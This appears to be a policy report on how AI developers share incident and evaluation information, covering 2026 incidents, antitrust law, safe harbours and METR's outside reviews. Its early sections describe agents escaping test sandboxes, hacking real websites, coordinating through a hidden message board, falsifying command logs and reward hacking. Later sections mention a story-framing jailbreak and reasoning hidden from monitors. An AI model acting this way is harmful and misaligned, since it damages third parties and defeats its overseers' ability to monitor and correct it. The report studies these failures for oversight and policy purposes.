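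Anthropic probably would not have found the incidents soon on its own. It had been running a company-wide security drive since April, but it wrote in August that this work had overlooked its tests, especially those run by outsiders.

Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July might also have prompted other developers to search their records, but it couldn't reveal that the attacker had come out of a developer's own test. OpenAI disclosed this five days later. Other developers can check little if they know only that an AI agent has attacked a company, but they know which records to read once they learn that it escaped from a test.

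Anthropic also used the disclosure for research. It deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulated situations, some based on what OpenAI had published about the Hugging Face break-in. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. Several of Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same hacking simulations. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing the details, without which it couldn't have built the scenarios based on the break-in.

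The announcement didn't change everyone's behaviour. AISI began its test on 25 July, four days after the announcement, with internet access switched on so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It had named several systems as off limits but hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI's monitoring caught the problem on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The monitoring was much better than Irregular's or Anthropic's, but there is no evidence that OpenAI's report was the reason.

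No public account shows that the first warning came through a confidential industry channel. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Anthropic's two accounts mention only the public disclosure. The Forum also had almost no time to act, since OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it publicly on 21 July. The Shared AI Findings Exchange didn't exist yet. A successful confidential warning might leave no public trace, so the lack of public evidence is a weak guide to what the Forum's members tell each other in other months.

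### What Irregular told its clients

A private channel through a supplier did matter later. Because Irregular was testing models for all four developers, one mistake in its setup exposed them all, but Irregular could also warn the others when one client discovered the mistake.

Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection until Anthropic's search found it. Probably, then, OpenAI's public report led Anthropic to search, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular checked its other clients' tests. But Irregular hasn't published its account, and it may have started looking for problems on its own after 21 July.

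| Client | What Irregular is known to have told it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic informed Irregular, and they then investigated together | 27 July |
| OpenAI | Its models had reached the internet, and one had broken into a real website; other developers had related incidents | 29 July for the first warning; the date of the remark about other developers is unclear |
| Meta | Its model was affected; the details are not public | Late July |
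| Google | Its model was affected; the details are not public | Late July |

Irregular could tell a client what the client's own model had done without anyone's permission, and it would have been hard to justify keeping quiet. Telling a client what a competitor's model had done might break a promise of confidentiality. The only evidence that Irregular did this is OpenAI's account, which doesn't show whether Irregular named the other developers. Any secret was short-lived in any case, because Anthropic published its report naming Irregular a day after Irregular first contacted OpenAI.

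It isn't public whether Irregular's contracts let it warn one client about a problem found in another's test. They might allow it, Irregular might have asked its clients for permission that week, or it might have spoken too generally to breach its contracts. The terms would matter if an evaluator discovered that one client's model had learned to hide its activity from a monitoring program that three other clients also use. A strict confidentiality clause would stop the evaluator from warning the other three. A developer could prevent this by agreeing in advance to a clause that lets the evaluator report any fault in shared equipment or software, without naming the client or describing its model.

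Irregular also had mixed incentives. Warning its clients quickly was the best way to keep their trust, but it meant admitting the same error to four of its most important customers. It seems to have acted fast, telling OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. AISI, a public body with no customers to lose, took six days to tell OpenAI about its own test, although it had stopped the tests and contained the activity immediately.

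Irregular said in a statement that the incidents weren't sophisticated and that no issues remained open. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called such restrictions "basic control measures". Irregular is also writing a paper on how to run hacking tests safely, which OpenAI says it will help share.

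### Warnings that never left OpenAI

OpenAI missed several signs of the problem before July and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, agents in its training runs began leaving each other messages through a shared service that OpenAI used to supply them with software. Late that month, an internal team saw some of this activity and noticed agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.

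The clearest warning came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in began. A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board. The people on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.

The agents' heavy use of the service made it crash on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed one of the weaknesses the agents had exploited and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response didn't yet understand that agents had been contacting each other, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

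In June this was a near miss, the kind that supporters of wider sharing want companies to report. If OpenAI had warned Anthropic on 27 June, Anthropic could have started its search almost four weeks earlier. The warning would have come too late to prevent the April incidents at Anthropic or the May ones at Google, but the affected organisations could have started repairs sooner. It might also have led somebody at another company to ask OpenAI why the test was still running.

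But the people who understood the warning signs hadn't made their importance clear to those who could have acted on them. A sharing agreement or a reporting law would probably have made no difference, because nobody senior at OpenAI knew there was anything to share. OpenAI has since described a procedure meant to fix this. It is defining which kinds of agent behaviour staff must report to senior staff, who joins the response and who may stop a test. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, which makes that incident easier to catch in hindsight.

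### What METR and Redwood examined

OpenAI's first announcement was incomplete, partly because OpenAI released it quickly. The fuller account came 36 days later, on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report and METR and Redwood Research published theirs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the inquiry worked.

Two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned only the first visit, but OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions about its data, then again to give them a more complete set. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents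 to analyse it. They admit that those analysis agents were often unreliable.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task but took part anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they had run, always on a small scale.

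The inquiry also corrected the first explanation of the attack. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had gone to Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR found that the agents could already work out the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the marking system would also check how they had got the answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked. In its August account, OpenAI agrees that many agents carried on for days after they had the right answer.

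The later reports suggest that impossible tasks were a larger part of the problem than the answer keys, which another developer might have concentrated on hiding after reading the July account. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. A developer that drops such tasks, or gives its agents an acceptable way to give up, removes much of the reason to cheat. The quick announcement was enough to start a search at Anthropic, but the slower reports were more useful for deciding what to fix.

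The inquiry covered little beyond the agents' behaviour. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later, which may be why Fortune (2026) described the inquiry as covering only 7 to 13 July. The investigators weren't allowed to examine the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response, so they couldn't ask why staff had let the test continue on 27 June. GovAI says the year's voluntary inquiries produced concrete lessons, but their narrow scope left important questions unanswered.

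OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators kept the right to state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it hadn't, except where noted in the text. OpenAI let them publish at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company contained more than 100. Competitors therefore had less to learn from than OpenAI did.

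METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for its experiments. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and cuts, but they stand by their conclusions.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that it was talking to METR about a similar review, a day after OpenAI publicly named METR and Redwood as its investigators. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI's example, or both companies may have turned to METR because it is the best-known evaluator. Anthropic's review was still at the planning stage at the end of August.

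### New rules for outside testers

The most concrete change at another developer came on 31 August, when Anthropic set out practices for everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. Anthropic had paused such tests by outside organisations after the incidents. It asked each organisation to commit to the practices and resumed the tests with them in place. It says it also follows the practices in its own tests. Each of the main practices corresponds to something that went wrong that summer.

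| What Anthropic asks of testers | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Run hacking tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every test | Irregular's environment had an open connection that nobody had noticed |
| Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision | OpenAI's agents found weaknesses that OpenAI didn't know about |
| Confirm that each task can be solved | Agents with unreachable targets or impossible tasks looked elsewhere |
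| List what the model may and may not touch, and phrase the limits as instructions | Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude took real systems for part of the exercise |
| Monitor the model's reasoning and actions live, and end any run that breaks the limits | Anthropic had relied mostly on checking samples afterwards |

The wording can matter because if a developer falsely tells a model that it has no internet access, the model may treat any website it reaches as fake. An instruction not to use the internet still makes sense if the connection turns out to be open. Anthropic has shown only that this instruction would have removed one reason for treating real websites as fake, not that it would have prevented the July incidents.

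Anthropic traces part of this work to OpenAI's disclosure, which showed that a model could break out of even a properly sealed sandbox. Anthropic had learned from its own incidents that it relied too heavily on a single layer of defence. It has since moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and has its own models look for ways through it. The advice to check that tasks are solvable may also draw on OpenAI's technical report, which appeared five days earlier. But two of Anthropic's own incidents began when Claude couldn't reach its intended target, so Anthropic could have learned this without the report.

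Having a developer write the rules for its own examiners has drawbacks. An evaluator that needs Anthropic's agreement to use the internet in a test has to explain the test in advance to the company it is examining. Tests will also lose some realism without internet access, which real attackers have. Anthropic allows exceptions where it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far. It doesn't describe any independent check that testers follow the practices, so it is again relying initially on its suppliers' word, as it did when it believed Irregular's environment was sealed.

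An evaluator with four large clients could also end up with four sets of rules. OpenAI promised in August to review how it approves outside tests and to bring together other developers, evaluators and national AI institutes to agree on common practices. Google said only that it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. In the statements reported in the press, neither Google nor Meta described a search of its own past tests like the one Anthropic finished in two days.

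Public reports also reached people who would never belong to a developers' group. Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that personal AI agents connected by email, chat and shared documents could pass on harmful instructions much as OpenAI's agents did in their sandboxes. Companies that run such agents could act on that warning only because OpenAI had published how its agents behaved.

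## How much of an evaluation result or incident report can be shared safely and lawfully?

OpenAI could publish its account of the Hugging Face break-in without giving readers the means to cause harm. Tarn, the invented developer, would have more difficulty writing about a biological test, because the transcripts may contain dangerous advice.

Tarn also has to consider competition law, which often leads to the opposite conclusion from safety concerns. Publishing the model's launch date endangers nobody, but telling one competitor the date in private could look like collusion. Tarn should never publish a dangerous transcript, but it could probably send one to a competitor's safety team lawfully. Sharing less when in doubt is therefore a poor rule, and Tarn has to decide about each part of a result separately.

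### The parts of an evaluation result

Suppose Tarn asks its model 200 unpublished questions about problems with growing viruses in a laboratory. The model answers 124 (62%) correctly, while virologists working alone average 45%. The Frontier Model Forum drew up reporting tiers for biological tests in 2025. The table below is a separate illustration for Tarn's case.

| Part | Who gains from it | How someone could misuse it |
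|---|---|---|
| Threat studied | Everyone, since it also shows what Tarn didn't test | A very specific description could suggest a promising method to a criminal |
| Test design | Evaluators and competitors who want to repeat or criticise the test | A developer could train its model to pass this kind of test without making it safer |
| Questions | Evaluators who want to repeat the test exactly | They show which steps cause trouble, so they can serve as a checklist |
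| Score | The public and governments | It points criminals to the most capable model and shows competitors how advanced Tarn is |
| Transcripts | Specialists who check Tarn's marking | They may contain the dangerous help itself |
| Safeguards tested | Competitors with similar filters, and the companies that host the model | They show which attacks still work |

A score of 62% could be alarming or harmless, depending on how hard the questions are, so Tarn should publish the virologists' average beside it. With only 200 questions, chance could also move the score by about seven points either way.

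Publishing the questions could spoil the test, even if they look harmless compared with the answers. They might end up in other developers' training data, and later models could then score well from memory. Tarn could instead let an external evaluator run the test on other companies' models and report only the results.

Some of this material may also be a trade secret. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing a training method therefore ends the protection, while sending it to someone under a confidentiality agreement normally doesn't. The risk of losing protection is a good reason to withhold the training method, but a weaker reason to withhold a test score, which shows competitors what the model can do but not how Tarn trained it.

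Companies can also use trade secrecy as an excuse. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, discusses training data as an example in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025). Developers often call their data commercially sensitive, and a dataset that competitors lack can be valuable. But critics allege that disclosure would also reveal copyrighted material and give its owners evidence for lawsuits. An evaluator who has read the full document could at least tell the public whether the withheld passages contain real trade secrets.

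### One result written for four readers

Tarn's external evaluator also found a phrasing that got past the model's refusals in 31 of 50 attempts. After Tarn added its biology filter, the same phrasing worked once in 50. Tarn could tell the public:

> Without safeguards, our new model gives competent help with some laboratory work on dangerous viruses. It answered 62% of 200 unpublished questions correctly, while virologists working alone averaged 45%. An outside evaluator confirmed this and found a way past the model's refusals. Our new filter stopped 49 of 50 further attempts. We are withholding the questions and answers because they could help someone cause harm.

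A criminal can learn from the published result that the model is worth attacking. That risk seems acceptable, because without the result the public couldn't judge whether Tarn should release the model.

A competitor needs to know about the weakness more than the score:

> Our model answered dangerous biology questions when the user placed them inside a certain kind of story. We attach the pattern, with harmless questions in place of the dangerous ones. It worked in 31 of 50 attempts before we added a filter and in 1 of 50 afterwards. Your models may have the same weakness. Please keep this within your safety team.

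Tarn has left out the launch date and how much computing power it used, because neither would help anyone fix the flaw. If both companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the Forum's agreement would also limit what the competitor could do with the warning.

Halyard, the cloud provider, can't repair the model, so it doesn't need the phrasing. It does need to know why the filter matters:

> The model you are about to host could help someone grow a dangerous virus if it ran without our biology filter. Run the filter in front of every copy, and tell us at once if it fails. Only the staff who operate and guard the machines hosting the model may read this notice.

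The last sentence would matter more if Halyard also built models of its own.

The government gets the most detail:

> We attach the scores by topic, the marking guide and the outside evaluator's report. Your cleared specialists can read the questions and transcripts at our office. The filter failed once in 50 attempts, so its true failure rate could be as high as one in ten. We plan to release the model on 3 March and run it in Oregon and Osaka.

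Reading the transcripts at Tarn's office avoids creating another copy that someone could steal or leak. The government also learns the launch date, which Tarn kept from its competitor.

### What a developer can tell others before training ends

A government may want to prepare for a model before it exists. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess their models' risks before and during training, as appropriate. They also promised to be open about how they do this, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Even then, they would give trusted parties, such as their home governments, fuller information.

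Belfield lists what a company could disclose under these promises before a training run begins. The company could share the start and end dates, the expected computing power, the contents of the training data, the danger level it predicts and the location of the machines. It could also describe how it will monitor the model during training, how it protects the project, and who will test the model and for how long.

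Commercial harm and public benefit vary from case to case, so he doesn't sort all of this into one list for the public and another for governments. For security, though, he suggests a clear split, in which a company could tell the public whether its protection meets its commitments, and tell the government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached and how. He sees little reason to hide who will test the model, since companies usually publish that after training anyway.

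Officials can check several of these figures against each other. The 100,000 rented chips in the earlier cloud example would perform 10^26 calculations in about a month. If Tarn told a government that it would train on that many chips for four months but declared a total of only 10^26 calculations, officials could ask what the chips would be used for during the other three months.

Belfield argues that disclosure would take companies little effort, because they already have the information. The commercial harm could be greater. A competitor that knows when Tarn's training will finish can move its own launch ahead of Tarn's, and one that knows how much computing power Tarn is using can estimate much of its spending.

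### What competitors may tell each other under US law

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead applies these rules to AI developers in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

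He thinks that developers run little risk when they test each other's models, share incident reports or build models together for safety research. Courts would probably uphold most such projects under the rule of reason. But if two developers agreed on a minimum price so that both could afford more safety research, a court could condemn the agreement without considering what they did with the money. It could do the same if one agreed to sell only to businesses and the other only to consumers.

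Exchanging information can cause trouble even without a signed agreement, because it can help competitors coordinate. Felstead gives launch dates and pricing plans as examples. Figures on computing capacity are also sensitive, because they reveal a company's costs and give clues about what it will release next. Testing an unreleased model raises a similar problem, since a competitor with access to it might work out Tarn's plans.

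An agreement to pause development carries the most risk. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed four ways for developers to stop work when one of them discovers a dangerous ability. Felstead assesses each under US law:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little risk because the developers haven't agreed to anything.
- The developers sign a contract to pause together. A court might well treat this as a limit on output and find it automatically illegal.
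- Each developer separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any company's model fails the auditor's tests. One company's failure would still stop another's work, but an independent auditor with fixed criteria would improve the case for applying the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Developers that obey it don't violate competition law.

Companies can lower the risk of cooperating by limiting what they share and making their decisions separately. If Tarn warns a competitor about a flaw and the competitor then decides to delay its launch, neither has agreed to limit output. But if Tarn's email adds "we'll hold our launch until you've fixed yours", the exchange starts to look like an agreement. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also advises companies to set rules for who may take part and to consider whether the arrangement shuts others out. Belfield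 suggests passing sensitive material through a third party or a government, which could hold Tarn's launch date without disclosing it.

Belfield also argues that publishing commercial information, or giving it to a government, shouldn't raise the concerns that come with telling a few competitors privately. That is sensible for a launch date, but public statements can still lead to lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that the plaintiffs base much of their case on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development and leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself.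 They would have to show that the leaders made a deal rather than merely shared an opinion.

All of this is US law, and a US exemption wouldn't bind the European Commission. The EU has its own rules, which exempt some joint research between competitors. It probably wouldn't welcome a coordinated slowdown, since its top antitrust official thinks competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

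### Whether developers need an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

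Several current and former US officials were closer to Lehane's view. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division that September, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", Mondaq reports.

Amodei and Lehane may have been referring to different kinds of discussion between developers. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's waiver as letting developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Lehane was defending safety work that had already begun, though Infocom notes that he gave no details of it. On Felstead's analysis, both could be right, because without a waiver developers can probably warn each other about a flaw but would take a serious risk by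 agreeing to pause.

The best argument for Amodei's request is that an official's assurance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who sued six days after his essay appeared. A company might reasonably avoid even lawful cooperation if it expected to spend years defending it in court. Lehane can reply that three of the largest developers were cooperating anyway. Fear of lawsuits therefore hadn't stopped all cooperation, but it might have led the companies to keep to the safest topics.

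Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to who would benefit from an antitrust waiver. He wrote that the rules for AI can't be "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission similarly compared requests for such waivers to "moat digging". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) went further and called the request a ruse, though it also proposed a way to structure safety talks.

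Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticises, so he has an interest too. His objection is strong against a waiver that lets the leading developers set standards or decide how fast everyone may develop AI, but much weaker against a waiver for warnings about flaws, since a warning doesn't stop Cohere from building anything. Members would still know about dangers that Cohere didn't. Congress could reduce that advantage by protecting only groups that pass urgent warnings to every developer able to keep them confidential.

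A proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is closer to this narrower kind of waiver. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Inclusion in the bill didn't make the exemption law, and Claims Journal called the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of 2026 slim.

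Developers can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a plan, without waiting for Congress. Under its business review procedure, a company describes what it plans to do, and the department replies that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Felstead suggests that AI developers hadn't used the procedure by late 2025 because a refusal to say would leave them more worried than before. Woodward's offer of a meeting may make a useful answer more likely. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance in September. In December 2024, it and the Federal Trade Commission had withdrawn their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors.

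In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether existing law was enough.

### What safe harbours protect

A company that avoids every competition problem may still say very little, because a frank report can become evidence against it. Suppose someone tries to copy a machine's memory in Osaka, and Tarn writes, "Our engineer saw the first alert on Monday and ignored it." Other developers would learn most from that sentence, but a regulator or an angry customer's lawyer would also quote it. Tarn's own lawyers might change it to "Tarn has identified opportunities to strengthen its monitoring", and then nobody would learn anything. Removing users' personal data from the report wouldn't solve this, because the embarrassing facts are about Tarn.

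In the September lawsuit, for example, the plaintiffs cite a July 2026 statement by senior employees of several AI companies in their case against those employers. The employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development while asking governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

A safe harbour can reduce this fear, but only within limits. The table compares five forms of legal protection in the United States, some of which fall short of a true safe harbour.

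| Protection | What it offers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation incident reports | No penalty for a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, if the pilot meets the other conditions | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations |
| Cybersecurity policy statement (2014) | An assurance from the federal antitrust agencies that properly designed sharing of technical threat information is unlikely to raise concerns | Lawsuits by states and private plaintiffs |
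| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | An exemption from antitrust law for exchanging signs of an attack and ways to stop it | Price-fixing, dividing markets and exchanging future competitive plans |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act (1993) | The rule of reason for joint research, and a way to avoid triple damages by notifying the government | Agreements that limit output or divide markets |
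| Business review letter | The Justice Department's present intentions towards one proposal | A later change of mind, and lawsuits by others |

The aviation rule works partly because of its deadline. A pilot who isn't sure whether anyone noticed a mistake has to decide quickly, and reporting is the safer choice. But the rule only protects the pilot against action by the aviation regulator, not against a claim by an injured passenger.

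The 2015 cybersecurity law protects companies more strongly than the 2014 statement because it changes the law itself, but it covers threats to information systems, so it fits only some AI incidents. OpenAI could probably use it to tell other developers how its agents got into Hugging Face's servers. It is a poor fit for Tarn's virus result, which doesn't involve an attack on a computer. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute, which Felstead supports, would fill this gap by exempting information that companies exchange to prevent, investigate or reduce any "frontier model risk".

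The 2015 law also protects only the act of sharing information, not the conduct that led to the incident. Even if OpenAI sent an excellent warning to every competitor, Hugging Face could still sue it for the damage.

Congress also gave the law only a ten-year term, which ended in September 2025, and the law has depended on extensions since then. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan included a renewal in a draft AI bill, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). A developer should therefore confirm that the exemption is in force on the day it sends a warning. If it has lapsed, the 2014 statement offers some reassurance about the federal agencies but wouldn't stop a private lawsuit.

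An executive order also directed federal agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, with companies that volunteer, as a new place to send such warnings (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The clearinghouse could make sharing easier, but only Congress, not the agencies running it, could create a new exemption from antitrust law.

If lawmakers try out a safe harbour for AI incidents, as GovAI recommends, they could borrow aviation's approach of protecting prompt reports of honest mistakes, but they would have to decide what counts as an honest mistake. OpenAI's staff chose to let the hacking test continue on 27 June, though no one has shown that they deliberately broke a rule. Excluding such choices from the safe harbour would leave out some of the most useful reports, but including them might protect a company that had simply been careless.

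## What do outside reviewers find that internal checks miss?

A safe harbour might make Tarn, the invented developer, more willing to report a mistake, but Tarn has to notice the mistake first. Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months that its biological weapons filters were off for about 50,000 contractors. Supporters of external audit think outsiders would catch more failures like this. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and those reviews give some evidence of what outsiders catch and miss.

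### Four kinds of outside check

| Check | What the outsider works from | What it can establish | What the outsider may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model, usually through an API | Whether the model can do something dangerous and whether its refusals hold | How the company uses and guards the model |
| Reviewing a risk report | The written argument, sometimes with private evidence | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Dangers that nobody thought to write about |
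| Auditing compliance | Records, logs and staff | Whether the company kept its own rules | Whether the rules are any good |
| Embedding evaluators | Internal systems and staff, often for months | Anything the evaluators think to ask about, within agreed limits | Whatever is off limits or takes too long |

Outside reviewers who see private evidence don't always control whether their findings are published. METR had such access when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review.

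Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company as well as the model, for example on whether it monitors every place the model runs. Apollo offers itself as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the contractor failure supports it.

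### What METR's questions turned up in 2025

Anthropic's first risk report, a 2025 pilot, covered sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed very little risk of this. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the report's full text, a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, and written answers to an "assurance checklist". The checklist sets out assumptions that METR's judgement depended on, for example that Anthropic hadn't trained the model to look less capable than it was.

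Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or punishes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to keep its intentions out of the text. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

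Anthropic had the information all along. It found the error because an outsider wasn't satisfied with the first answer.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, because Anthropic had fixed many of the others. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing anything for a monitor to read.

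METR's own checks were fairly limited. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by publication. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models.

Anthropic planned to cut some passages from the public text and asked METR to comment on them. METR considered the size of the cuts, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. The cuts were small and mostly covered training methods. METR thought they were reasonable, but persuaded Anthropic to describe some of the missing evidence to readers in general terms.

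Anthropic gave similar access for its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received a version with five passages that the public couldn't read, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Why the February 2026 evidence fell short

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. This is the risk that AI systems able to do research on their own could speed up technical progress so much that people lose control of it. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the results were not very informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's central question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

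METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults with a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The lowest answer an employee could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 privately put the chance at 40% or at zero. Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, which METR thought might nudge them towards reassuring answers.

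Five employees at first gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the 11 whose answers were reassuring. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but following up only on worrying answers can bias the result toward reassurance.

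METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but METR argued that progress could still accelerate enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

In the summary published in May, METR (2026) wrote that, based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

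Anthropic responded by preparing two corrections. METR expected the company to state that one employee had never answered and to describe the improvements to the tools as "modest" in the report. So METR dropped two of its complaints in an updated review, but kept its objections to the survey's design and to the argument, which rewording couldn't fix. Anthropic didn't use its veto or cut anything from either version of the review.

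### What the public August report left out

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 public report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished text was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate for the speedup of just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

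The public sentence was accurate based on that estimate, but it left out how close the figure was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and said it looked to her as if the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed. Anthropic itself decides when a model has passed the threshold that can make an outside review compulsory.

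METR published a longer study on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

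Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

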